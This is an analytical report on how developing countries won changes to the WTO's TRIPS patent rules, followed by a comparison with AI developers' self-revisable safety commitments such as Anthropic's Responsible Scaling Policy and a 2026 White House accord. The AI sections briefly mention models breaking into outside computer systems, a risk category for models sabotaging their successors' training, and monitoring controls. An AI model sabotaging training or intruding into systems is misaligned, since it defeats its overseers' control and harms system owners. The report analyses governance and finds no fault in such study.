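Predictions of the harm vary widely. In *The looming spectre of 'non-violation complaints'*, Gopakumar, a legal adviser at the Third World Network, warns that any country that issues a compulsory licence now invites a legal challenge. This seems too strong, because the United States and Switzerland have both said that non-violation complaints cannot reach measures covered by an exception in TRIPS, and they would find it awkward to argue the opposite before a panel. Gervais considers complaints about the enforcement of patents and copyrights more plausible than complaints about medicines. The blog post on the moratorium's future adds that the United States had not filed a WTO complaint of any kind since 2019, and considers a case unlikely.

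Gervais and the South Centre agree that threatened complaints pose a greater risk than litigated ones. A trade negotiator can mention the possibility of a complaint while asking for stricter patent rules, and a small health ministry may decide that a new policy is not worth the trouble. The South Centre lists lawful policies that governments might abandon for this reason, including price controls, compulsory licences and strict standards for granting drug patents.

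The collapse of the WTO's appeals body makes the risk harder to judge, since a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing. But Gopakumar notes that some members have agreed to arbitration instead, and that the EU can retaliate on its own authority against countries that block a ruling. Blocking a ruling may therefore offer little protection to a country that accepts arbitration or depends on the European market.

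Talks have made little progress since May. China has supported reviving the two moratoria together, and the chair of the General Council planned to resume consultations on digital duties after the summer. The council made no decisions at its October meeting, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported. On 30 November the WTO's director-general told members that substantive talks had not resumed in any area of negotiation, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is in 2028. The General Council could restore the moratorium before then, as it did in 2019, but that would also require consensus.

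The United States also has less reason to make a deal than it had in Yaoundé. Since 8 May 2026 it has belonged to a group whose members have promised not to charge digital duties on one another. The group now has 25 members, including the EU, Japan and Argentina. Dozens of countries have made the United States similar promises in other agreements. A WTO-wide ban would still cover the remaining members, but developing countries can no longer expect as much in return for agreeing to it.

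### Stricter patent rules in bilateral agreements

The group on digital duties is an example of forum shifting, the tactic that American companies used in the 1980s to move intellectual property from WIPO into the trade talks. After TRIPS took effect, the United States used it again for patents by negotiating with countries individually. Developing countries could block stricter standards at the WTO, but each found it harder to refuse a large export market on its own. The resulting obligations are called TRIPS-plus rules because they go further than TRIPS requires.

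Patent extensions are the simplest TRIPS-plus provision. A drug company applies for a patent years before regulators approve the drug, so it may have much less than twenty years to sell the drug under patent. A TRIPS-plus agreement can require the government to extend the patent to make up for the delay.

A generic drug maker normally shows that its product is equivalent to the original, and the regulator relies on the original company's clinical trials. Data exclusivity stops the regulator from doing this for a set period, often five years. If a country approves a new drug in 2028 and the patent expires in 2030, a generic maker that cannot afford its own trials has to wait until 2033 under five years of exclusivity. The rule can also keep a generic off the market when there is no patent, or when the government has issued a compulsory licence. Developing countries kept this requirement out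 of TRIPS in the Uruguay Round, but some later accepted it in bilateral agreements.

The free trade agreement between the United States and Jordan, signed in October 2000, is an early example. It requires an extension of the patent term if the approval process cuts the term unreasonably short, and it protects test data on new uses of old drugs for three years. It allows compulsory licences only to correct anti-competitive behaviour, for public non-commercial use or emergencies, or if the owner fails to supply the market by production or import. Jordan had therefore already given up much of its freedom to choose its own grounds for a licence when the ministers at Doha affirmed a year later that every WTO member had that freedom.

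In exchange, Jordan got duty-free access to the American market for nearly all its goods, phased in over ten years. A government could reasonably judge that exports and jobs were worth more than a power it might never use. But the gains go mainly to exporters and their workers, while patients and the health budget bear the cost of the patent rules. The concession also reaches beyond the United States, because Article 4 of TRIPS generally requires a member to extend any advantage it grants one country's nationals to the nationals of all other members. European and Japanese drug companies can therefore benefit from the rules the United States negotiated, without their governments having to offer Jordan anything in return.

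The reciprocal trade agreements that the United States concluded in 2025 and 2026 put more emphasis on relief from its own new tariffs. The agreement with Argentina deals with patents on modified versions of existing drugs. Some countries refuse to patent a minor change to a known medicine, such as a new salt of the same compound, because a series of such patents can keep generics off the market long after the first patent expires. Section 3(d) of India's Patents Act is the best-known rule of this kind. The Swiss company Novartis challenged it in the Indian courts as a breach of TRIPS and lost. According to Gopakumar, the agreement with the United States requires Argentina to repeal its own equivalent "expeditiously".

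Argentina would find this hard to reverse. A later government could leave the agreement, restore the old standard and refuse new applications, but patents already granted would normally last until they expired, up to twenty years after filing. In this respect TRIPS-plus rules are closer to path dependence than a veto is, because each year under them adds rights that the next government has to respect.

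Gopakumar reports that generic versions of liver and kidney cancer drugs in India can cost up to 97 per cent less than the patented products. A programme in Thailand that used generic versions of seven patented medicines saved $370 million over five years and treated 84,158 more patients. These figures come from a campaigner and measure what countries gained by using the flexibilities in TRIPS, so they would overstate the cost of a TRIPS-plus rule to a country that was not going to use them. Limits on compulsory licences cost such a country little, but data exclusivity applies to new drugs automatically and can delay generics even if the government never considers a licence. Drug companies reply that stronger protection encourages them to launch new medicines sooner, so a fair estimate would have to count any earlier access as well as higher prices.

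The lapse of the moratorium could make these agreements even stricter. Gopakumar notes that several free trade agreements tie their own provisions on non-violation complaints to the WTO moratorium. Depending on the wording of each agreement, partners may now be able to bring such complaints without going to the WTO.

### A treaty on genetic resources

Developing countries have also moved between forums. Many are rich in plants, animals and microbes with commercial uses, and have long complained that foreign companies patent inventions based on these resources without permission or payment. In 1995, for example, the US patent office granted a patent on using turmeric to heal wounds, which Indian families had done for generations. An Indian research council got the patent cancelled two years later by producing old texts that described the practice.

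Biodiverse countries wanted to make patent applicants disclose where their genetic material came from, so that patent offices and source countries could check for such problems. They pursued the idea at the WTO, where ministers at Doha told the TRIPS Council to examine how TRIPS relates to the Convention on Biological Diversity. The council has discussed this for 25 years without agreeing to change TRIPS. Negotiations at WIPO were also slow, but in May 2024 they produced a treaty that makes disclosure mandatory for inventions based on genetic resources.

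The treaty was a success for countries that had lost out in the first move from WIPO to the trade talks. It creates an obligation for patent applicants that developing countries had failed to get into TRIPS. But its rules are weaker than a TRIPS amendment would probably have been. The treaty will bind only the countries that join it, and it needs fifteen of them to take effect. Governments generally cannot cancel a patent because the applicant failed to disclose a source, unless there was fraud. WIPO also still has no equivalent of the WTO's trade sanctions.

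The WIPO treaty had not entered into force when the TRIPS Council discussed it in November 2026. Some members said that the treaty complemented their work on TRIPS and that the council's talks should continue. Several others said that WIPO was the right place for the issue and that parallel talks would cause confusion and duplication, the WTO reported. Developing countries' success at WIPO has given opponents of a TRIPS amendment a new argument. The South Centre also lists disclosure requirements among the lawful policies that a non-violation complaint might target, so a country that carries out the treaty could still face a challenge at the WTO.

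## Which features made correction possible

Developing countries won changes to TRIPS in 2001, 2003 and 2022, along with several extensions for LDCs, but in 2026 they lost the moratorium on non-violation complaints. WTO members needed consensus every time, so the consensus rule alone cannot explain why most attempts succeeded and one failed, but six other features might.

| | Doha Declaration, 2001 | Export waiver of 2003 and amendment of 2005 | COVID-19 decision, 2022 | LDC extensions, 2005 to 2021 | Moratorium, lapsed in 2026 |
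|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible crisis | Yes: AIDS, then anthrax | Yes: AIDS | Yes, but easing by 2022 | Not needed | No |
| United coalition | Yes | On the need, less on the terms | Yes | Yes | Nearly all members, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the package |
| Alternative supply | Yes, mainly from India | Yes, from India | Limited without the original makers' help | Yes, from India | Not at issue |
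| Divided opposition | Partly | Little sign of it | Yes, from May 2021 | No: the US and EU were both reluctant | Yes: mainly the US and Switzerland opposed it |
| Something powerful states wanted | A new trade round | Safeguards against resale | Little sign of it | Little sign of it | A ban on digital duties |
| Default if talks failed | Existing rights, still in dispute | Export limit stays; after 2003, the waiver continues | Export limit stays | TRIPS applies in full, but LDCs have a right to more time | Protection lapses |
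| Result | Won | Won | Won in part | Won, for fixed periods | Lost |
| Later use | Frequent | One order | None reported by the end of 2025 | Widespread for medicines | None |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. For example, the opposition in 2001 looks divided because European negotiators offered ideas on exports and the United States was reconsidering its own policy on compulsory licences. But the American magazine Mother Jones listed Germany and Britain alongside the United States and Switzerland as objectors to the patents text.

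No single feature separates the wins from the loss. A crisis preceded three of the wins, but LDCs didn't need one because they could rely on the treaty's promise of more time. The moratorium, the one loss, lapsed even though its opponents were few and isolated. Offering powerful states something in return has had mixed results. Rich countries' wish for a new trade round helped secure the Doha Declaration, but the moratorium's link to digital duties helped end it.

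### The default as a source of bargaining power

Sell (2010), in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*, calls the default a "reversion point", the situation the parties return to if they reach no agreement. Parties with a comfortable reversion point can demand more. Sell argues that the United States obtained TRIPS partly by changing this point for everyone else. In 1986 Brazil and India assumed that if they refused a trade agreement on patents, the subject would stay at WIPO, where the United States had repeatedly failed to get stronger rules. By the late 1980s, refusing meant facing American trade penalties.

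Suppose a government values its existing patent law at 0 and TRIPS at minus 5. It will refuse TRIPS if it can then keep its current law without penalty. If refusal also brings tariffs that it values at minus 8, it will sign, although TRIPS is no better for it than before.

Sell thinks a large market alone was not enough to make trade threats work. The American market was already large in 1979, when the United States failed to get an international code against counterfeit goods. The United States later gained trade laws that let officials threaten a country's access to that market over patents, and a trade office with the staff and industry contacts to make those threats.

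Developing countries had no comparable tool, but events sometimes moved the reversion point in their favour. By November 2001, the drug companies had dropped their South African lawsuit and Cipla had published a far lower price for HIV drugs. If the Doha talks had failed, patent owners would still have faced cheap generics and hostile publicity. During the COVID-19 talks, the reversion point probably moved against developing countries, because vaccine supplies grew while members negotiated and opponents of the waiver had less to fear from delay.

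### What five related episodes cannot prove

If the entries in the table are right, they can disprove that a feature is always necessary, but they can't prove that any feature caused a win or measure how much it contributed. Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and the five episodes cover at most five of them.

The episodes are not independent either. In the Doha Declaration, ministers ordered the work that led to the export waiver and began the LDC exemption for medicines, so one success accounts for parts of three columns. Many of the same governments took part each time and could learn from the previous episode. The one loss is also hard to compare with the wins, because developing countries were trying to keep an old concession rather than gain a new one. Ministers had renewed it since 2001 under the same default, so the default explains how it could lapse but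 not why it lapsed in 2026.

This comparison leaves out attempts that never produced a WTO decision. For 25 years, developing countries have asked for a TRIPS rule on the disclosure of genetic resources. Including this and similar failures might change which features seem important.

Studying a few cases closely still has advantages. Odell's *Negotiating Trade*, a 2006 collection on developing countries' trade talks, uses one to three cases at a time because governments negotiate in private and no statistics exist on their strategies. Researchers first have to reconstruct what happened from archives and interviews. Such studies have produced several rival explanations of the TRIPS record, and researchers can check each one against episodes its author did not consider.

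### Health instead of property

In *Reframing the issue* (2006), Odell and Sell emphasise framing in their explanation of how a coalition "lacking obvious power" made significant gains at Doha against drug companies and their home governments. American companies had won TRIPS by describing the copying of inventions as theft. In 2001 developing countries presented TRIPS as an obstacle to treating the sick. Trade ministers can defend property against theft more easily than they can explain to voters why a patent should come before an AIDS patient.

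*Developing country coalitions in the Doha round*, a thesis on the trade round that began in 2001, supports this account. It finds that the coalition on TRIPS and health relied mainly on moral arguments and its knowledge of the subject, while other coalitions combined moral arguments with offers of mutual gain or used their collective power to coerce. Abungu and colleagues likewise attribute the change in patent rules largely to the narrative that developing countries adopted, and they expect narratives to matter in AI governance too.

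The COVID-19 decision is hard to reconcile with this explanation. India and South Africa could use the same frame, and the pandemic threatened rich countries as well as poor ones. Yet the two countries waited more than 20 months for a decision that mainly lifted one export limit. Their frame may have been weaker than it looks, because opponents could also appeal to health by arguing that patents had helped to produce the vaccines. Framing probably helped to get both subjects onto the agenda and made a flat refusal embarrassing, but it had much less effect on the terms.

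### Campaigners in rich countries

A frame also needs people to spread it. According to a standard theory in economics, campaigners for cheaper medicines should have struggled to organise. If a patent rule earns one company $100 million and costs ten million people $10 each, the company has a strong reason to lobby, but few of the ten million will bother. *The Access to Knowledge Mobilization and the New Politics of Intellectual Property* (Kapczynski, 2008) examines why a large movement formed anyway.

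Kapczynski's explanation is "frame mobilization", the idea that people have to interpret their situation before they can act on their interests. The high price of HIV drugs did not by itself make patents a political issue. Senior South African officials denied that HIV caused AIDS and rejected the drugs as toxic. Drug companies said high prices reflected the cost of research. Activists instead described treatment as a human right, which connected AIDS patients in Africa with human rights organisations in Geneva and New York. They also had to persuade people that patents and trade rules were the reason patients could not get treatment.

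The movement gave the drug industry a new organised opponent. Sell notes that during the Uruguay Round, no well-organised group in the United States opposed the government's position on intellectual property, so negotiators did not have to weaken their proposals at home. At Doha, according to a newspaper report that Kapczynski quotes, activists matched the industry's lobbyists. Forman (2008), in *"Rights" and Wrongs*, sees the turning point slightly earlier, in the public anger over the companies' lawsuit against South Africa, and argues that human rights claims combined with protest changed the international approach to AIDS treatment in Africa.

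These accounts explain what happened in 2001 well, but they explain the export amendment poorly. Kapczynski credits campaigners with securing the first amendment to a core WTO agreement, but describes the gain as only "marginally more flexibility" to use generic medicines. Some campaigners opposed making the export system permanent. Protesters could embarrass ministers into promising a solution, but trade officials then spent years negotiating the details of labels, quantities and notices that determined whether anyone would use the system.

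Kapczynski also warns that a movement that argues in legal terms may adopt its opponents' language and end up strengthening the law it set out to criticise. In the Doha Declaration, for example, ministers affirmed governments' right to protect health but also reaffirmed their commitment to TRIPS.

### Work in several international bodies

Developing countries and their allies also took their complaints about TRIPS to bodies dealing with public health, human rights, biodiversity and plant genetic resources, whose mandates suited them better. Legal scholars call this strategy "regime shifting". In these bodies, the countries could obtain studies, resolutions and declarations to cite when they returned to the WTO. Unlike the American companies of the 1980s, developing countries mostly moved towards bodies that would listen sympathetically but could not punish anyone.

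An Open Society Foundations study (2009) follows the campaign before Doha through the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, and through protests on American campuses. The strategy also helped block new rules. In 2004 Brazil and Argentina proposed that WIPO adopt a "development agenda" that would give more weight to poor countries' needs. Kapczynski reports that observers credited the resulting debate with derailing a patent treaty that the United States and the European Union wanted.

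Taking the issue to other international bodies could do little for the moratorium. Only WTO members could renew it, and a resolution from a health or human rights body would not have answered Brazil's objection to the digital half of the package. A decision outside the WTO did help Bangladesh in the same year, when the UN General Assembly prolonged the country's TRIPS exemption by keeping it on the list of least developed countries (LDCs). Regime shifting is therefore most powerful where a WTO rule depends directly on a decision made outside the WTO.

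### Countries with their own drug makers

Some scholars put less weight on ideas and more on who owned factories. *The Politics of Patents and Drugs in Brazil and Mexico* (Shadlen 2009) compares two countries that began in almost the same position. In the 1990s both adopted patent laws stricter than TRIPS required. Both banned parallel imports and granted "pipeline" patents on drugs already invented but not yet on the market. Neither let generic makers prepare for regulatory approval before a patent expired.

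The two countries then moved in opposite directions. Brazilian law guaranteed free HIV treatment, which cost nearly $5,000 per patient a year by the late 1990s and took up a third of the health ministry's drug budget. From 1999 the government made compulsory licences easier to issue and gave its health regulator a say over drug patents. The regulator rejected 53 applications that the patent office had approved. It accepted about 69 per cent of those it reviewed, but in 42 per cent of these cases the applicant first had to narrow its claims. In Mexico, a legislative proposal cited Brazil as its model, but patent owners took control of the reform and secured stronger protection.

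Shadlen attributes the difference between Brazil and Mexico to their local drug industries. Brazil's health ministry could find allies among independent local drug companies. Mexico had few left, partly because the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) had cut tariffs and ended the preference for local firms in government purchasing. An earlier working paper by Shadlen calls such an industry "the key variable" in efforts to reform patents to improve access to medicines. Shadlen rejects two other explanations. NAFTA's rules don't explain the difference, because they would have allowed Brazil's reforms. A shift to the left in Brazil's government doesn't explain it either, because President Cardoso, who championed the strict patent law of 1996, also began the reforms.

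In Argentina, President Carlos Menem wanted to please the United States by exceeding its demands on patents, but strong Argentine drug companies stopped him, according to a review of Shadlen's later book published by the LSE (2018). According to slides from a National Academies event, patent policy in the 1990s changed the structure of each country's industry, and the surviving firms then determined which coalitions could form in the 2000s. A country that gave up its generic makers early therefore also lost the people most likely to demand a change later, which is path dependence in the strict sense.

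Shadlen was explaining national laws and did not claim to explain bargaining at the WTO. Others have concluded more broadly that Indian and Brazilian factories gave developing countries their leverage. The LDC extensions fit this conclusion least well, since most of the countries that won them had little drug industry of their own. But Indian factories helped make the LDC exemption for medicines useful, because they could supply HIV drugs.

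### Officials and lawyers at home

Many governments that had criticised TRIPS did not use the freedom it left them. *The TRIPS Implementation Game* (Deere 2008) compares how developing countries put the agreement into national law between 1995 and 2007. A surprising number adopted higher standards than TRIPS required. Others missed their deadlines, which gave them more freedom in practice than the treaty allowed.

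Deere doubts that any single cause explains this variation, and gives weight to foreign pressure, competing ideas and domestic politics. The countries that made most use of flexibilities had an overall policy on intellectual property and consulted a wide range of ministries and experts. The countries that had been most active in negotiating TRIPS also had the most expertise on it. IP-Watch (2007), reporting on a presentation of Deere's findings, said that most governments elsewhere deferred to their national patent offices, which large donors strongly influenced.

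The treaty itself encouraged this dependence. Article 67 requires developed countries to give poorer members technical help on request, including with drafting laws and training staff. Sell observes that the donors had little incentive to teach officials how to use the treaty's flexibilities. Associations of patent and copyright owners were prominent members of the American group that coordinated the training. Some of the poorest countries in Africa adopted some of the world's strictest intellectual property laws after working with their regional patent organisation.

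Legal capacity is a convincing explanation of which governments used complicated rights, but a less convincing one for the LDC exemption for medicines. Many LDCs used the exemption, although their governments had fewer patent lawyers than almost any others, because doing so took only a letter to a supplier. How much expertise a government needs to use a right depends on how negotiators designed it.

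The effect of negotiating capacity is also difficult to separate from that of domestic industry. Brazil and India had experienced negotiators, large generic drug makers and a long record of opposing stronger patent rules. There are too few such countries to determine which advantage mattered most.

### Winning a change and using it

Scholars disagree in large part because they are explaining different outcomes. Odell defines a gain by comparing the terms of an official agreement with the position before the talks, and leaves out later market effects. By that measure, the export amendment and the COVID-19 decision were both gains. Deere and Shadlen study what governments did with the flexibility they had, and patients can benefit only if governments use it.

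A crisis, a sympathetic framing of the issue and organised campaigners mainly help to win a formal change. Ministers respond to them because refusing would look bad or put another goal at risk. These pressures can fade before anyone tries to use the change, as they did with COVID-19 vaccines.

Whether countries use a correction depends on practical matters, starting with how many parties must cooperate. Under the export system, a government needs a foreign manufacturer and a foreign government to take part. If each of the three independently had a 50% chance of agreeing, all three would agree only one time in eight. An LDC that promises not to enforce a patent needs only a willing supplier.

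The supplier must also know how to make the product. A 2003 presidential directive in Brazil required the owner of a patent under compulsory licence to hand over technical knowledge. The 2022 vaccine decision had no such requirement. National law must also allow the licence, and the government must be willing to face complaints from companies and their home countries.

Terms that help a change win agreement can also make it harder to use. Rich countries accepted medicine exports with detailed safeguards against resale, and those safeguards discouraged manufacturers. Ministers were able to agree at Doha because the wording was loose, but health officials then had to defend their own reading of it. The LDC exemption for medicines avoided much of this difficulty because its opponents secured a time limit instead of conditions on each purchase.

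## AI commitments that their authors can rewrite

WTO members have amended TRIPS once in three decades, whereas Anthropic issued eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them within about three months.

These changes were revisions, not renegotiations, because a company that publishes its own framework is the only party bound by it. Customers, governments and rival companies may rely on the framework, but they have no vote on it. A company has someone to renegotiate with only if it made the promise jointly with other companies.

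Easy revision is useful while the science is unsettled. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until a filter for dangerous requests is in place. If the filter also blocks ordinary medical research, the developer can correct the rule within weeks, whereas a WTO amendment would take years. But the developer can drop the rule just as quickly if it would lose customers by delaying a release. Pierson noted that legislators sometimes give up the power to break a promise so that others will believe it, but a developer that can rewrite its promise at will keeps that power.

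### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. It grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), with stricter ones for more capable models. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what such models would require. ASL-3 mainly addresses the risk that people with limited resources and skill could use a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

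*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's central promise, which was to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level.

The promise had an exception from the start, and Anthropic later widened it. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, required only that another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which happens routinely when several companies are racing. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, though it said it would also invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund conclude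 that all the commitments were conditional in principle, but the exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be firm.

Anthropic also used the 2024 revision to deal with its own lapses. The company reported in its public change log that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and those in one field had not been designed to show the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That may be right, and outsiders might never have known about the lapses if the company had not disclosed them. But Anthropic could change its rule to fit its practice, an option India did not have when it lost its TRIPS case in 1997 and had to change its law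 to comply.

Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025. In March it added a threshold for models that could greatly help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model that same month, so it relaxed part of the standard at about the time it had to start complying.

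### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Its existing safeguards stayed in place, and the changes mostly concerned what the company would do about more capable future models.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied duty to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable | No such duty |
| Protection of model weights from state-level thieves | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
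| Safeguards for future models | Requirements for two levels ahead | Requirements for the next level only |
| Models that can do AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, with a similar case only recommended to the industry |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | At least ASL-3 protections, whatever rivals do |
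| Public reporting | Mainly reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future plans | Broad standards, some of them undefined | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

The Risk Reports cover every model Anthropic has released, and any it uses only internally that pose significant extra risk. In them the company estimates the overall risk and explains why it decided to go ahead. It may argue from marginal risk, the danger its model adds to what other companies' models already pose. If it does, its board must approve the report, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board. An independent reviewer examines a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the public version.

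Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. It added a risk category for models that might sabotage the training or use of their successors, and removed radiological and nuclear risks without giving a reason. It kept an officer responsible for compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures.

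Williams and Freund point to a less visible change in the starting point for future safeguards. Previously, Anthropic would start with strong safeguards and might lower them if competitors' were weaker. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

The new starting point does the most harm when rivals have similar policies, which is also when voluntary cooperation had the best chance of working. Suppose two equally advanced developers are each considering an expensive security measure. If both follow the old rule, both start with the measure, and neither gives the other a reason to drop it. If both follow the new rule, each waits for the other and neither adopts it. If one has no policy and doesn't intend to adopt the measure, the other can go without it under either rule.

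### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that safety is a collective action problem, in which each company bears the burden of its own caution but the risk depends on all of them. It says that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also cited the research organisation RAND, which considered security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

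Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

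Williams and Freund report another argument, about incentives. Crossing a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, but said that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold. The timing fits two accounts. A critic could say that Anthropic changed the threshold as its models approached it. The company could reply that nobody could tell where the threshold was, and that it had published the report without having to.

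The argument about collective action is strongest for security against foreign states, since a company cannot keep a promise to do something that is not yet possible. The argument is weaker for pausing, which a company can do by itself. It then depends on judging that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than with Anthropic paused, and Anthropic has a large financial interest in that conclusion. A company could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any loosening of its commitments, because it can usually point to a less careful rival.

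### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Some critics accused Anthropic of making its commitment look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave that impression and failed to correct it. They also report a dispute about how strong the original promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, calls the move away from "implied" commitments to pause the biggest change in that version, while others think the company had committed itself more firmly than "implied" suggests.

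Anthropic had never announced reaching a point where its policy required a pause, so by its own account it withdrew the promise to pause before it applied, rather than breaking it. But the promise mattered only for a time when it would be hard to keep. People who joined or supported the company because of the promise lost the same assurance as if it had been broken, and they had no say in the decision.

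Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. In their view, its alternatives were to keep the promise and fall behind, or to keep it and use the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its models added. They prefer Anthropic's choice to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks.

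They still have objections. A pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have prompted governments to act. They do not expect the same reaction to a report in which a company admits that risk is too high and releases its model anyway. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without depending on rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability.

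Anthropic made three smaller revisions that spring. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. A company doesn't need a policy to do that, so the clarification mainly shows how far pausing had moved from a duty to an option. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This partly addressed the objection about self-assessment, because someone other than the managers can now start a review. In May the company redefined its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

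### Similar exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other large developers had already made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than that developer's. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said it might adopt them only if others adopted similar ones.

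OpenAI's clause was the most demanding of the three, because it required that a rival had already released a dangerous system and that OpenAI announce what it was doing. Anthropic's 2024 exception could apply before a rival had released anything. Google DeepMind named no particular event, which left it the most discretion. Each company could use or rewrite its exception without anyone else's consent.

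### The White House commitments of 2023

Companies have also made joint promises, which they can in principle renegotiate. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration to test models internally and externally before release, guard against hackers and disloyal insiders, label AI-generated content, and share information about risks. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, made matching commitments that September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The later group accepted terms that others had settled, much as countries joining the WTO accept TRIPS.

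Compliance was uneven. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored the public evidence for 16 companies, including Apple, which had joined later. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, but the average was about half, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting their model weights. A company may do more than it discloses, particularly on security, so a zero does not prove a breach. But unless a company gives outsiders access, the public has no better way to check a voluntary promise than by looking at what has been disclosed.

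### The accord of September 2026

The Trump administration made its own voluntary arrangements with the industry. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports on an August 2026 framework for government review of frontier models. Officials did not publish the text, which displeased smaller developers. A secret commitment is even easier to change than a published one, because outsiders cannot tell when it has changed.

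The second arrangement was public. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. The signing followed a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

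1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

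The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the accord, including a statement that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense. None of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop.

The signatories appear to have settled little about how to change or enforce the accord. Press accounts mention regular meetings but no amendment procedure, so it is unclear whether one company could block a new standard or ignore it. The accounts also mention no way for outsiders to complain. The auditor reports to a committee of the company it audits, and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the document states no consequences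 for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

Supporters see the accord as a sensible beginning, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that existing laws would punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates answer that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

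The accord originally had no dates, but the six companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December 2026 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to check on model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
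| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying |

Setting these dates is the closest any of these American commitments has come to a renegotiation, because the companies and the government together made a shared promise stricter. TRIPS members took four years to turn a promise at Doha into an agreed amendment, while the parties to the accord needed about nine weeks. They could move fast because they were few and gave up little. The companies set no date for an auditor to finish its work, and a company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to meet these commitments.

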